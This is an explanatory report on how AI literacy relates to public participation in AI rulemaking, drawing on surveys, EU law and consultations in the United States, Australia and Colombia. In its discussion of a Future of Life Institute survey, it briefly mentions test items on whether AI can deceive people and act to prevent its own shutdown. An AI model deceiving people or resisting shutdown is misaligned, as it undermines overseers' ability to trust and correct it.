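# AI literacy and who gets heard in AI governance

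## What are AI literacy and AI rulemaking, and how could one affect the other?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a person needs to understand, use and judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including knowledge of who governs them and how. AI rulemaking is the process by which public bodies such as parliaments, ministries and regulatory agencies make binding rules for those systems. More loosely, the term also covers official guidance, technical standards and companies' voluntary commitments, since much AI policy takes these forms.

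People differ widely in what they know about AI, and few of them ever try to influence the rules. AI literacy could affect rulemaking if those who understand the technology speak up and officials listen to them, so that the rules come out to their liking. According to *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), policymakers struggle to understand AI themselves, so they rely on the academics and business leaders who developed it or invested in it. These experts often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate AI. The familiar fear is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the interests of the firms it is supposed to restrain. But these experts also tend to have money, staff and a strong reason to care, any of which might explain their influence just as well as their knowledge might.

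### What counts as AI literacy

Most researchers start from a definition that comes from education research. *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) defines AI literacy as the competencies people need to judge AI critically, to communicate and collaborate with it, and to use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Long and Magerko read 150 documents, from university syllabuses to opinion polls, to find out what AI experts think non-technical people should know and what those people already believe. They group 17 competencies under five headings: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it, and how people perceive it. These competencies require basic computer skills but not programming, because in their view most people who deal with AI in daily life will never need to program it.

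*AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (2025), a review of how schools and universities teach the subject, calls Long and Magerko's framework the most influential in the field. It also criticizes the radically different ways educators interpret the term "AI literacy." A group at the University of Hong Kong, for example, covers mostly the same topics as Long and Magerko but puts ethical issues under a separate heading.

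Article 3(56) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also defines AI literacy. It describes the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that should let three groups "make an informed deployment of AI systems" and become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. The groups are providers (who develop AI systems and put them on the market), deployers (who use them in their work) and affected persons. The wording fits affected persons badly, because someone whose loan application an AI system has scored doesn't deploy anything, so only the part about awareness applies to them.

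In recital 20, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, legislators gave "democratic control" as one purpose of AI literacy. But they wanted affected persons to know how decisions made with AI's help would affect them, which is less than knowing how to change the rules. The duty in Article 4 was narrower still, originally requiring providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others operating AI on their behalf. Legislators softened this duty in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing the burden on smaller firms. Companies must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. Neither version requires companies to teach the public.

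AI literacy can mean at least three different things. One is technical knowledge, such as how a model learns from data and why it makes mistakes. Another is skill in getting good work out of a chatbot and noticing when its answer is wrong. The third is civic knowledge, which means knowing which body is writing the rules, what powers it has, when it seeks public input and how to reach it.

A person can have any one of these without the others. An engineer may know in detail how a model learns and have no idea that an agency is drafting rules about it. A trade union officer may know the agency, the deadline and the official in charge, but little about training data. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, similarly distinguish between using AI in context, questioning it critically and taking part in its governance, and they stress that these are not successive stages. They looked at four published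 frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). All four contained plenty on operating AI and checking its output, but nothing of substance on taking part in governance. Lund and Teel explain this by saying that the institutions that write AI literacy curricula are typically the same ones that build AI systems. This explanation doesn't fit their own sample well, since it consists of a government department, a university and intergovernmental bodies. The gap matters more than the motive, because if the usual frameworks leave out civic knowledge, tests built on them will miss what may be the most useful kind of knowledge for anyone who wants to influence a rule.

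Tested AI literacy is a score on questions with right answers, while self-rated literacy is how much people say they know. The two can differ, if only because people form theories about systems they do not understand. Long and Magerko note that many people report knowing little about AI and still develop "folk theories" of how an algorithm works, which guide how they behave towards it.

### How the public gets a say

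The most common channel is the consultation, in which a public body invites anyone to send in views, though most people do not. Governments run consultations in different ways. Aaronson and Moreno compare an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI, a Colombian online form about a national roadmap for adopting AI, and an American request for comment on AI models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are openly available.

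The United States has a more formal procedure for binding rules, called notice-and-comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must generally publish a proposed rule in the government's official journal, take comments from the public and consider them before the rule can take effect. A request for information is less formal. The agency asks for views before it has proposed a rule, or without intending to propose one, so commenters have more room to shape the question but less assurance that the agency will act.

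All these channels gather views only from people who come forward. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls instead select their participants. In a citizens' assembly, organisers draw a group by lot so that it mirrors the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it, then survey them again to see whether their opinions have changed. Both include lay participants, who attend as members of the public rather than as specialists or representatives of an organisation. Both also give participants some knowledge of the subject, so people who knew little beforehand may still be able to contribute.

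The usual way to measure how much influence participation offers is the Spectrum of Public Participation, a one-page document from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2, 2018). It sets out five levels, and a public body makes a different promise at each one.

| Level | What the public body promises | What it looks like in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | A factual explanation of a decision, with no call for replies |
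| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input influenced the decision | Written comments or hearings at set points |
| Involve | To see that concerns are directly reflected in the options, and report on their influence | Two-way discussion from the beginning and at several stages |
| Collaborate | To build people's advice into the decision as far as possible | The public helps to develop the options and identify the preferred one |
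| Empower | To carry out what the public decides | Participants take the final decision |

Most of the channels through which people comment on AI are at the second level, "consult." The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement*, which is not about AI but reflects how American agencies work, describes "consult" as the basic minimum for public input. Officials ask for input and consider it, but there is no dialogue or chance to work through disagreements. The guide does not count "inform" as participation, and it says "empower" is often unavailable because the law generally forbids agencies to hand over their power to decide. IAP2 may be moving toward the same view of "inform," the bottom level. According to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), a working group recommended in July 2026 that "inform" should no longer count as engagement.

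IAP2 Australasia's *IAP2 Public Participation Spectrum* treats the different levels of participation as legitimate, depending on the goals, time and resources available, so a low level is not a fault in itself. But the promise at the second level, "consult", includes telling people what difference their input made. An agency that collects comments on AI and never reports back on this has fallen short of that level.

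The spectrum measures how much influence participants are promised, not the quality of their discussion. A citizens' assembly can deliberate carefully for months and still count only as consultation if the government that convened it has promised only to read the report.

### Where knowledge could make a difference

Literacy could matter at three steps, and it need not matter equally at each.

The first is taking part. To comment on an AI rule, people have to realise that AI affects their lives, find out that the government is asking for comments, believe they have something worth saying, and find time to write it. Technical knowledge helps with the first step and perhaps with the confidence to speak. Long and Magerko point out that many people do not recognise when they are dealing with AI. Finding out about a consultation depends on civic knowledge and on the government's efforts to publicise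 it. Aaronson and Moreno fault all three governments they studied for not publicising their calls for comment widely.

Officials then have to take the comment seriously. In the United States, this depends largely on whether the comment is substantive, meaning that its arguments or evidence are specific enough that the agency has to address them. Technical vocabulary may help, either because people who use it make better arguments or because their arguments sound better. A benefits claimant who can't explain an algorithm may also offer specific evidence by documenting how it miscalculated a payment.

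The last step is changing the outcome. The test is uptake, meaning a traceable effect on the decision and not just an acknowledgment. A well-argued comment can fail here because the minister has already decided or the law leaves no room for the change. Some firms can also influence decisions without submitting a comment. Aaronson and Moreno observe that the large technology firms already have political weight because of their economic power.

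Sometimes the decisive choice comes before all three steps, when someone writes the questions. *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, by Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, gives an example from a 2023 British government survey in which people picked the greatest risks of AI from a list of nine. Environmental damage was not on the list. The paper uses the case to argue for more AI literacy. It seems to me a better argument for a different questionnaire, because even respondents who knew all about data centres could not have chosen environmental damage.

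### What else could explain the pattern

If people who know more about AI comment more and get more of what they want, literacy might be the reason, but there are at least five other possible explanations.

Education could give people both knowledge of AI and the habit of writing to officials. Money pays for lawyers and policy staff, and free time matters because consultation papers are long and deadlines are fixed. A trade association or union can watch for chances to comment and draft a reply, so its members need to know very little themselves. People whose income depends on an AI rule have good reason to learn about AI and to comment on the rule, even if learning about AI does not make them more likely to comment. Aaronson and Moreno describe typical respondents as policy insiders who follow government closely and already have a voice in the capital, which fits several of these explanations.

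Taking part in AI governance may also increase people's AI literacy. Lund and Teel expect participants to come away with a richer understanding of AI. If they are right, some of the literacy found among commenters is a result of commenting.

Advocates of AI literacy offer little direct evidence that it leads to civic action. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia cite a media literacy programme that strengthened adolescents' intention to engage in civic life, then write that "we might suppose" AI literacy would do something similar. That wording is fair, but the inference still extends from media literacy to AI literacy, from adolescents to everyone, and from intending to act to acting.

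A convincing test of the first step would compare people who are alike in education, income, occupation and stake but differ in tested knowledge of AI. Better still, researchers could teach a randomly chosen group about AI and count who later responds to a consultation. To test the second step, they could show officials the same argument in technical and in everyday language.

### An invented example

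A modest difference at each step could produce a lopsided result. In a hypothetical population of 1,000, 200 people know AI well. When the government opens a consultation, 5% of these 200 people send a comment, as do 1% of the other 800. That makes 10 comments from the knowledgeable group and 8 from everyone else, so a fifth of the population has written 56% of the comments.

Now suppose officials treat half of the knowledgeable group's comments as substantive, and a tenth of the other group's. That leaves 5 comments from the first group and, on average, 0.8 from the second. The knowledgeable fifth then accounts for 5 of the 5.8 comments treated as substantive, or 86%.

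| Invented figures | Know AI well | Everyone else | Share of those who know AI well |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Comments sent | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Comments treated as substantive | 5 | 0.8 | 86% |

The odds of a person being knowledgeable start at 1 to 4. Knowledgeable people are five times as likely to comment, so the ratio of their comments to everyone else's is 5 to 4. Their comments are also five times as likely to be substantive, which raises the ratio to 25 to 4 among substantive comments. If each of their substantive comments were also twice as likely to change the rule, the ratio would reach 50 to 4, and they would have written 93% of the comments that changed it. Because these differences multiply, the imbalance can arise without anyone being deliberately excluded. The gap in commenting rates is only four percentage points, and 190 of the 200 knowledgeable people,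 like nearly everyone else, don't comment.

The effect of this skew in who speaks depends on what the two groups want. It would do the silent majority little harm if both groups would write the same rule, but it could do a great deal of harm if the knowledgeable fifth mostly works for AI companies.

The example doesn't prove that literacy is the cause. The figures would be the same if the 200 were instead described as people whose employers pay them to follow AI policy. Suppose a course brought the other 800 up to the same level of knowledge. If knowledge was the reason people commented, 5% of all 1,000 would now comment, and the government would receive 50 comments. If their jobs were the reason, the government would still receive 18.

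## How unequally is knowledge of AI spread, and does it predict who takes part?

In a survey of 5,119 American adults by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, 96% had heard at least a little about AI and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). But people who have heard a lot about AI can still be wrong about it. Most people do badly on factual questions about AI, and using it every day doesn't guarantee doing much better.

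### What people know when researchers test them

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults simple questions about how AI works. Punya Mishra's blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reviews the answers. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Only 39% knew that AI learns to write from huge amounts of existing text, while a third thought programmers had written rules for it. Only 28% knew that a chatbot composes its reply by guessing which words should come next. The most common answer, chosen by 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database.

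That mistake is more understandable now that many chatbots search the web before they reply. It still matters, because people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database have less reason to doubt them, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 37% of American adults use AI tools to research topics they are curious about. About half of the Searchlight respondents (51%) knew that AI systems make things up, but the question used the term "hallucination", so it tested vocabulary as well as understanding. YouGov (2026) tested only vocabulary and found that 34% of Americans knew what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the technology behind chatbots).

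The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University, asks people whether statements about AI are accurate. According to the university's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 5,154 adults took a 12-statement version in the summer of 2026 and got 48% right on average, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Schumann, of Rutgers's communications office, described the project's late-2024 test, which had eight statements and allowed the answer "not sure". That answer earned no more than a wrong one. Someone guessing at all eight would have had a 36% chance of getting at least five right, the mark for "high knowledge", yet only 23% of the nearly 4,800 respondents reached it. This doesn't mean that Americans know nothing, because the test rewards willingness to guess. Part of any gap between groups may therefore reflect confidence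 rather than knowledge.

*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) presents a longer test, the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), with scores from about 500 people. The table shows its results alongside those of the American surveys.

| Groups compared | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree / no college degree | At least five of eight statements right | 29% / 20% | Schumann |
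| Income over $100,000 / under $25,000 | At least five of eight statements right | 27% / 19% | Schumann |
| Academic degree / none | Average AICOS score | 31.0 / 26.9 | *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* |
| Men / women | Average AICOS score | 29.7 / 28.1 | *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* |
| Generation Z / baby boomers | Know what "LLM" stands for | 60% / 18% | YouGov |
| Daily users / all adults | Average on 12 statements | 49% / 48% | Rutgers University |
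| Regular users / all adults | Know how a chatbot composes a reply | 27% / 28% | Punya Mishra's blog |

Education makes the most consistent difference, but it is far from decisive. On AICOS, the gap between people with and without a degree is a little over half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen graduate would outscore a randomly chosen non-graduate about 65 times in 100. For men and women the figure is 56 in 100, close to an even chance. In the Rutgers survey, 71% of people with graduate degrees fell short of "high knowledge".

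The effect of age depends on what the test measures. Young people are far more likely to know what "LLM" means, but AICOS scores don't correlate with age. Older people did better on the 16 questions about what AI can already do in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. People aged 55 or over made up 47% of the high scorers, and people under 35 made up 36% of the low scorers.

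Differences in knowledge between countries are harder to establish because international surveys tend to measure how people feel about AI, not what they know about it. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, and that concern was lower in many of 24 other countries, but these results don't show which public knows more. Even research on attitudes covers countries unevenly. Of the 251 studies reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), 28.3% covered the United States and only 10.4% compared several countries.

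### Confidence without knowledge

In the 2026 Rutgers University survey, 59% of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works. Among daily users, 82% said so, but they scored only one percentage point above the average. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the report, said that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". That may be right, but it could also be that confident people take up AI sooner. Either way, people's own ratings of how well they understand AI are a poor measure of what they know.

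In the Bryson Gillette survey, people's ratings of their own AI knowledge could differ widely from their scores. Adults under 55, especially young men, were more likely to claim working or advanced knowledge. More than half of those over 55 claimed only a basic understanding, yet that age group made up nearly half of the high scorers. Among high scorers of all ages, 45% said their knowledge was basic.

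Users of AI also rate their own knowledge higher in Italy, where *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) asked people whether they had a good knowledge of language technology. Those who used generative AI rated themselves almost one standard deviation higher than those who didn't. The American surveys asked different things, and when they tested knowledge, users did better on only some questions. In the Searchlight survey, frequent users were more likely than non-users to know how AI learns to write, and YouGov found that 41% of daily users knew what "LLM" stands for, against 34% of all adults. But regular users did no better than other people on how a chatbot composes its reply, and non-users were slightly more likely to know that AI makes things up (52% to 49%).

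Researchers often rely on self-ratings of AI knowledge because they are easy to collect. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on AI in medicine, found 76 studies that assessed what participants knew about AI. Of these, 66 asked participants to rate themselves and only 10 tested them.

If people who call themselves knowledgeable are more likely to comment on AI policy, the cause may be their confidence rather than their knowledge. How much people use AI would also be a misleading measure of literacy. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 67% of American men and 58% of women used AI in their personal lives in November 2025, a wider gap than the AICOS scores would lead one to expect.

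### Do people who know more want different rules?

The best-known finding on knowledge and attitudes is that people who know less about AI are typically more receptive to it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) showed this in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, using cross-country data and six further studies. Four surveys showed that people expect the opposite.

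Literacy in this research means objective knowledge of AI, and receptivity means interest in having AI carry out tasks, according to a summary by ARF, an advertising research body. Tully and colleagues found that people with lower literacy were more receptive to AI, more likely to see it as magical, and more likely to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities. They were not more receptive because they thought AI more capable or more ethical, or because they feared it less. Longoni and the other two researchers report that the pattern changed for tasks that people don't associate with human qualities.

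The original paper's finding is narrower than its title. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed public data from the third study, which asked people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. Averaging over all five, he also found that people with lower literacy used AI more. When he separated text tools, such as chatbots, from the rest and adjusted for demographics, the link stayed strong for the other tools (a coefficient of −0.377) but was too small to distinguish from zero for text tools (−0.090). So in this study, people with lower literacy had tried a wider range of less common tools, but there was no clear sign that they used chatbots more.

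People who want AI to write a poem may still want the government to regulate AI companies. The Bryson Gillette survey is more useful for judging views on regulation. Almost three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and that option was among the three most popular in every group, regardless of its members' knowledge, education or party. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 59% of Americans wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

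High and low scorers differed in how much they worried and whom they trusted. Among high scorers, 79% thought the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to build AI that far exceeds human ability, compared with 48% of low scorers. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, low scorers put technology companies first, while high scorers chose international scientific organisations.

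Some of this link between knowledge and worry may, however, come from the choice of questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published the survey, and the test asked whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to answer yes to both, which the survey counts as correct. A test about training data and word prediction might show a weaker link.

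The same survey also found a split between people who score well and people who work with AI. Among AI and machine-learning workers, 52% supported "unrestricted development", compared with 46% of people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert and 39% of low scorers. These figures need caution because respondents could support several approaches at once, and the approach AI workers supported most was still heavy regulation. But they suggest that "people who know about AI" covers two groups who would want different rules. A consultation dominated by high scorers would lean towards tighter rules, while AI workers and self-described experts would bring more support for letting companies develop AI without restrictions.

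Knowledge is only one influence on these views, and perhaps not a large one. Biały and colleagues concluded that support for AI or resistance to it is "not merely a function of knowledge", and also reflects culture, ethics and trust in institutions. Earlier surveys had found no consistent relationship between attitudes to AI and either education or income, according to *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which surveyed 1,330 American adults. Americans have also not become more enthusiastic about AI as they have become more familiar with it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021, even as far more of them heard a lot about it and began to use it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that use rose while opinions worsened.

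### Experts and the public

The divide looks much larger between professional experts and the public. In a comparison Pew published in April 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but only 17% of the American public did. Despite this difference in optimism, nearly equal shares of experts (56%) and the public (58%) worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

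*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 members of the American public, representative by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. The public feared that AI would get out of control and saw few benefits, while the influential figures saw many benefits and emphasised regulation.

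The two groups answered different questions. The public entered their hopes and fears on an interactive website, while three of the researchers extracted the influential figures' views from their *Time* interviews, which focused on each person's achievements. Someone interviewed about founding a company is likely to talk about what it might accomplish. The two positions are also less opposed than they seem, since fear of losing control is a good reason to want regulation. Moreira and colleagues suggest that influential people talk about regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money, but motives can't be determined from an analysis of interviews.

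The list included many people whose standing came from money or position: 11% were billionaires, 33% held top executive posts, and only 19% came from universities. The academics, the younger members and the people who weren't billionaires held views closer to the public's than the list as a whole did. If knowledge explained the gap between the elite and the public, the academics should have been further from the public. Women and people of colour on the list often disagreed with women and people of colour in the public sample, so adding them to an expert panel would not by itself bring in the views of those groups.

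### Does knowledge lead people to take part?

None of these surveys counted who went on to write to an official or attend a hearing. *Translating AI literacy into public participation in AI policy*, an American survey experiment with 2,000 adults, comes closer. It examines whether AI literacy affects participation, and whether it does so through people's confidence that they can deal with AI, their trust in it, their sense that it is relevant to them and their feeling of civic duty. The study was scheduled for presentation at a conference in April 2026, and its published summary describes the design but gives no results.

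Those routes might work against each other. Learning how a chatbot composes its answers could make people more confident about discussing AI but less trusting of it. Lower trust might lead some of them to complain and others to conclude that nobody would listen. If an experiment finds no overall effect, two opposing effects may have cancelled out. Measuring participation by asking people what they would do will also probably overstate what they actually do.

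Liu, Makady and colleagues (2024), in *When citizens support AI policies*, also point to the importance of confidence. In a national online survey of 1,252 people, those who followed AI news discussed AI more, those who discussed it knew more, and those who knew more supported AI policies and regulation more strongly. The strength of this chain depended on "AI efficacy", roughly people's belief in their own ability to deal with AI. But the survey measured support for policies, which people can hold without telling the government.

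Political scientists have a well-established account of why people take part in politics. *Voice and Equality* (1995), by Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady, gives three reasons why many Americans don't: they lack the means, they lack the interest, or nobody has asked them. The means are money, time and "civic skills", such as writing a letter or speaking at a meeting. People with more education tend to have jobs that use these skills and to belong to networks where people are asked to take part. Knowledge of the subject plays a smaller role in this account.

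That fits the AI surveys, because the knowledge gaps they found are too small to produce a large gap in participation. Suppose only AI knowledge affected participation, and 5% of people with high knowledge commented on an AI rule, compared with 1% of everyone else. In the late-2024 Rutgers test, 29% of people with graduate degrees and 20% of people without a college degree had high knowledge. People with graduate degrees would then comment at a rate of 2.16% (0.29 × 5% + 0.71 × 1%), and people without a college degree at 1.8% (0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 1%). Even with a fivefold effect of knowledge, the first group would be only 1.2 times as likely to comment as the second. If they are actually five or ten times as likely, something else must explain most of the difference.

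This calculation could be weak because it relies on a crude eight-statement test that rewards guessing, and a better test might find wider gaps. It also doesn't cover the specialist knowledge that helps someone write a detailed comment on a technical standard, which is much rarer than the knowledge these surveys measure and probably much more concentrated among people who work in the field. General AI literacy might do little to explain who takes part, while specialist knowledge might explain a good deal about whose comments officials use.

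### People who acted without technical training

People with no particular training in AI have sometimes influenced decisions about it, usually when it threatened something they already understood. Data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, are the clearest case. Residents can form a view about water, electricity bills and noise without knowing how a model learns. In an Annenberg survey reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 21% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area and 49% were opposed.

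Such opposition changed a decision in Tucson, Arizona. Residents objected to the water and electricity that a proposed data centre called Project Blue would use, and in August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, a step the developer needed to get city water. But the developer went on to pursue the project outside the city.

Unions have also won terms on AI. American film and television writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023, and under the contract that ended the strike, studios can't treat AI output as a writer's work or require writers to use AI. The negotiation required expertise in how studios assign credit and pay, which the writers had. But it produced a private contract, which binds only the studios that signed it.

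Authors who objected to AI companies training on their books went to court instead. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books. The authors had lawyers to handle the technical and legal detail, much as the writers had a union.

These successes made the news, so they don't show how often similar efforts fail. They do show that people can succeed without technical knowledge if they work with an organisation that has it or the dispute doesn't depend on it. But they do need civic knowledge. Data & Society's *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) describes workers who used collective bargaining and activists who put pressure on local permitting, all of whom first had to learn how these processes work.

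### Literacy courses as a remedy

One response to low participation is to teach people about AI. *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes a free public course that tries to do this without mathematics or programming. Small groups meet for five 90-minute sessions with a facilitator who needs no deep expertise. Participants write recipes for chicken noodle soup as examples of algorithms and argue about whose is best, which introduces the idea that "best" depends on who is judging and what they value. Later sessions cover how computers learn from data, the ethics of self-driving cars and bias in hiring software. The last session uses a fictional child protection agency that scores families for risk, and invites participants to give their opinions on AI laws.

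In two rounds of the course in 2023, participants rated their understanding of AI before and afterwards on a scale up to 10. The average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 in the first round and from 4.19 to 5.89 in the second. Only 12 people in the first round and 18 in the second completed both surveys. All were librarians or other professional staff at New York University who had chosen to attend. There was no comparison group or test. AI users can feel much better informed without scoring much higher, so these ratings can't show how much anyone learned. Most participants still called their grasp of algorithms fuzzy or moderate.

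Stoyanovich and colleagues did not measure whether anyone later took part in policymaking, but participants' comments suggest that the course made some of them want to. One said, "I hadn't thought much about regulation." The course was about taking control of technology and ended by encouraging people to speak up about AI laws, yet several participants still asked for concrete steps that ordinary people could take. The researchers proposed an extra module on such opportunities.

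Data & Society, a research institute, wants to begin with that question. It invites libraries, parent groups and other local organisations to help write courses in "AI Civics", which would teach people how to influence a school district's AI policy or their local government's use of AI. It plans to work with these partners until 2029. The approach seems better suited to encouraging participation than lessons on writing prompts, but the institute has not yet produced evidence that its students take part more. Lund and Teel make a similar, more theoretical case that someone with modest technical skills who asks why a system frames a question in a particular way is closer to having a say over it than a highly skilled user who treats AI only as a productivity tool and so remains a consumer of it.

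Data & Society also criticizes AI literacy campaigns for blaming workers when they can't find good jobs, rather than blaming the economic conditions that make good jobs scarce. It cites research by Anuli Akanegbu in Atlanta, where government and industry urged a mainly Black workforce to become AI-ready without saying which skills that required, so workers could be blamed for not meeting an undefined standard.

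The same objection applies to participation. If a government publicises a consultation badly, writes it in jargon and allows three weeks for replies, it can blame the poor response on the public's ignorance and recommend more education. But it could fix the consultation in weeks, and for less money than teaching millions of people. Literacy courses would still be useful, because even readers of a clear document need to be able to tell when an official's answer is evasive.

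Article 4 of the EU's AI Act at least makes organisations, rather than individuals, responsible for AI literacy. But it covers only people who work with AI, so a recruiter who operates a hiring system should get some training, while applicants rejected by the system have no right to any.

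## Who answers when governments ask for views on AI?

Very few people answer government consultations on AI, and who answers varies widely between consultations. Academics sent most of the replies to a Colombian consultation in 2024. A year later, private individuals wrote about 93% of the comments on the US government's AI Action Plan. Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference. People write in large numbers when a policy threatens their income and someone they listen to tells them about the deadline.

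### Three calls for comment

Aaronson and Moreno compared three consultations held in 2023 and 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, ran the one on open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Australia's industry department and Colombia's science ministry ran the other two. None of the consultations proposed a binding rule.

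NTIA received 326 comments and Colombia received 73. Australia received 510 submissions and published 447, because some respondents wanted theirs kept confidential. Aaronson and Moreno listed the respondents and sorted them by how they described themselves.

| Who wrote | United States (326) | Australia (447 published) | Colombia (73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| Firms | 9% | 24% | 25% |
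| Universities, think tanks and research bodies | 8% | 15% | 58% |
| Non-profit and civil society groups | 5% | 14% | 4% |
| Business associations | 3% | 7% | no such category |
| Public bodies and officials | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Other | 1% | 3% | 1% |

The Colombian figures are hard to compare with the others. Colombia's online form asked people which sector they worked in, so a professor writing on her own behalf would count as "academia" there but could count as an individual in the United States. Aaronson and Moreno describe all 73 Colombian respondents as individuals, though they report that the form made it difficult to tell who was speaking for an organisation. Still, 79.5% of respondents claimed expertise in education, research and innovation, so the ministry heard mostly from specialists.

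Australia also held 12 live events with a total attendance of 549, more than the number of written submissions. One of these, a virtual town hall, had 345 participants. The department released no details of who attended, so it is unclear whether the events brought in ordinary Australians or the same organisations that wrote in.

The consultation materials suited people who already knew the subject. NTIA supplied some background, definitions of key terms and nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Spending ten minutes on each sub-question would have taken almost nine hours. Most respondents answered just a few, and some seemed confused by how many and how specific they were. Australia offered a discussion paper, an overview, further reading and links to earlier consultations, but these materials assumed some familiarity with AI governance and risk.

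Colombia's ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened and didn't attach it to the call for comments. One respondent complained that it was hard to find. The form was open only from 29 January to 6 February 2024, so anyone who heard about the consultation late had little time to look for the draft.

Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, announced the American request in speeches at Washington think tanks, and the agency then published it in the government's official journal. People could reply online, by post or by telephone, and could call staff with questions, but only if they knew about the request. Colombia relied on the ministry's website and its social media accounts, where a post appeared five days before the deadline. Australia made more effort, holding live events and accepting responses for about nine weeks.

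Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the Robodebt scandal may also have made Australians more willing to comment on AI. Robodebt was an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded repayments from people on welfare, and a public inquiry reported on it while the consultation was open. They don't test this idea, but it is plausible, since Robodebt had given many people a reason to care about algorithms.

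### What the governments did with the answers

In a speech in Washington on 21 March 2024, Davidson said NTIA had "listened to concerns", although the comment period had six days left. He didn't explain what the concerns were. NTIA published its report in July and advised the government to monitor open models for now rather than restrict them. That probably pleased many commenters, since the anonymous ones in particular strongly favoured open-source AI. But according to Aaronson and Moreno, the report didn't show how comments had influenced it, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

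Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry credited citizens with improving the document, and told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its technical team had carefully analysed the proposals and incorporated relevant ones. But the final version kept the structure and content of the draft and didn't mark any changes. The ministry had enough time to read the 73 replies, but not long to rethink a national policy in response, and it had already consulted academics and industry leaders before it asked anyone else.

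Australia's interim response to its public consultation on AI, published in January 2024, set out people's concerns alongside the measures the government planned to take. It responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual, among others. The clearest result of the consultation was a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI, which the government set up in response to calls for specialist oversight. The group operated until the end of September 2024.

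Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless rate all three countries the same, at "inform", "consult" and "acknowledge". They rate none as "responsive" because, in their view, no government really took the comments and changed its policies. "Acknowledge" and "responsive" are additions to IAP2's scale, and they hide a difference that the original would show. "Consult" comes with a promise to report back, which Australia largely kept and the United States and Colombia did not. The Australian advisory group was a modest result, but people can trace it to the submissions.

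### Were the respondents insiders?

Of the 326 American comments, 241 came from individuals, which casts doubt on Aaronson and Moreno's conclusion that the respondents were "insiders and not the broad public". Individuals can be insiders too. A lobbyist or an AI researcher may write in a private capacity, and someone who reads the government's official journal isn't typical of the public. But 81 of the 241 were anonymous, and although a few mentioned a profession, such as "artist" or "systems engineer", nobody can establish how many had any influence in Washington.

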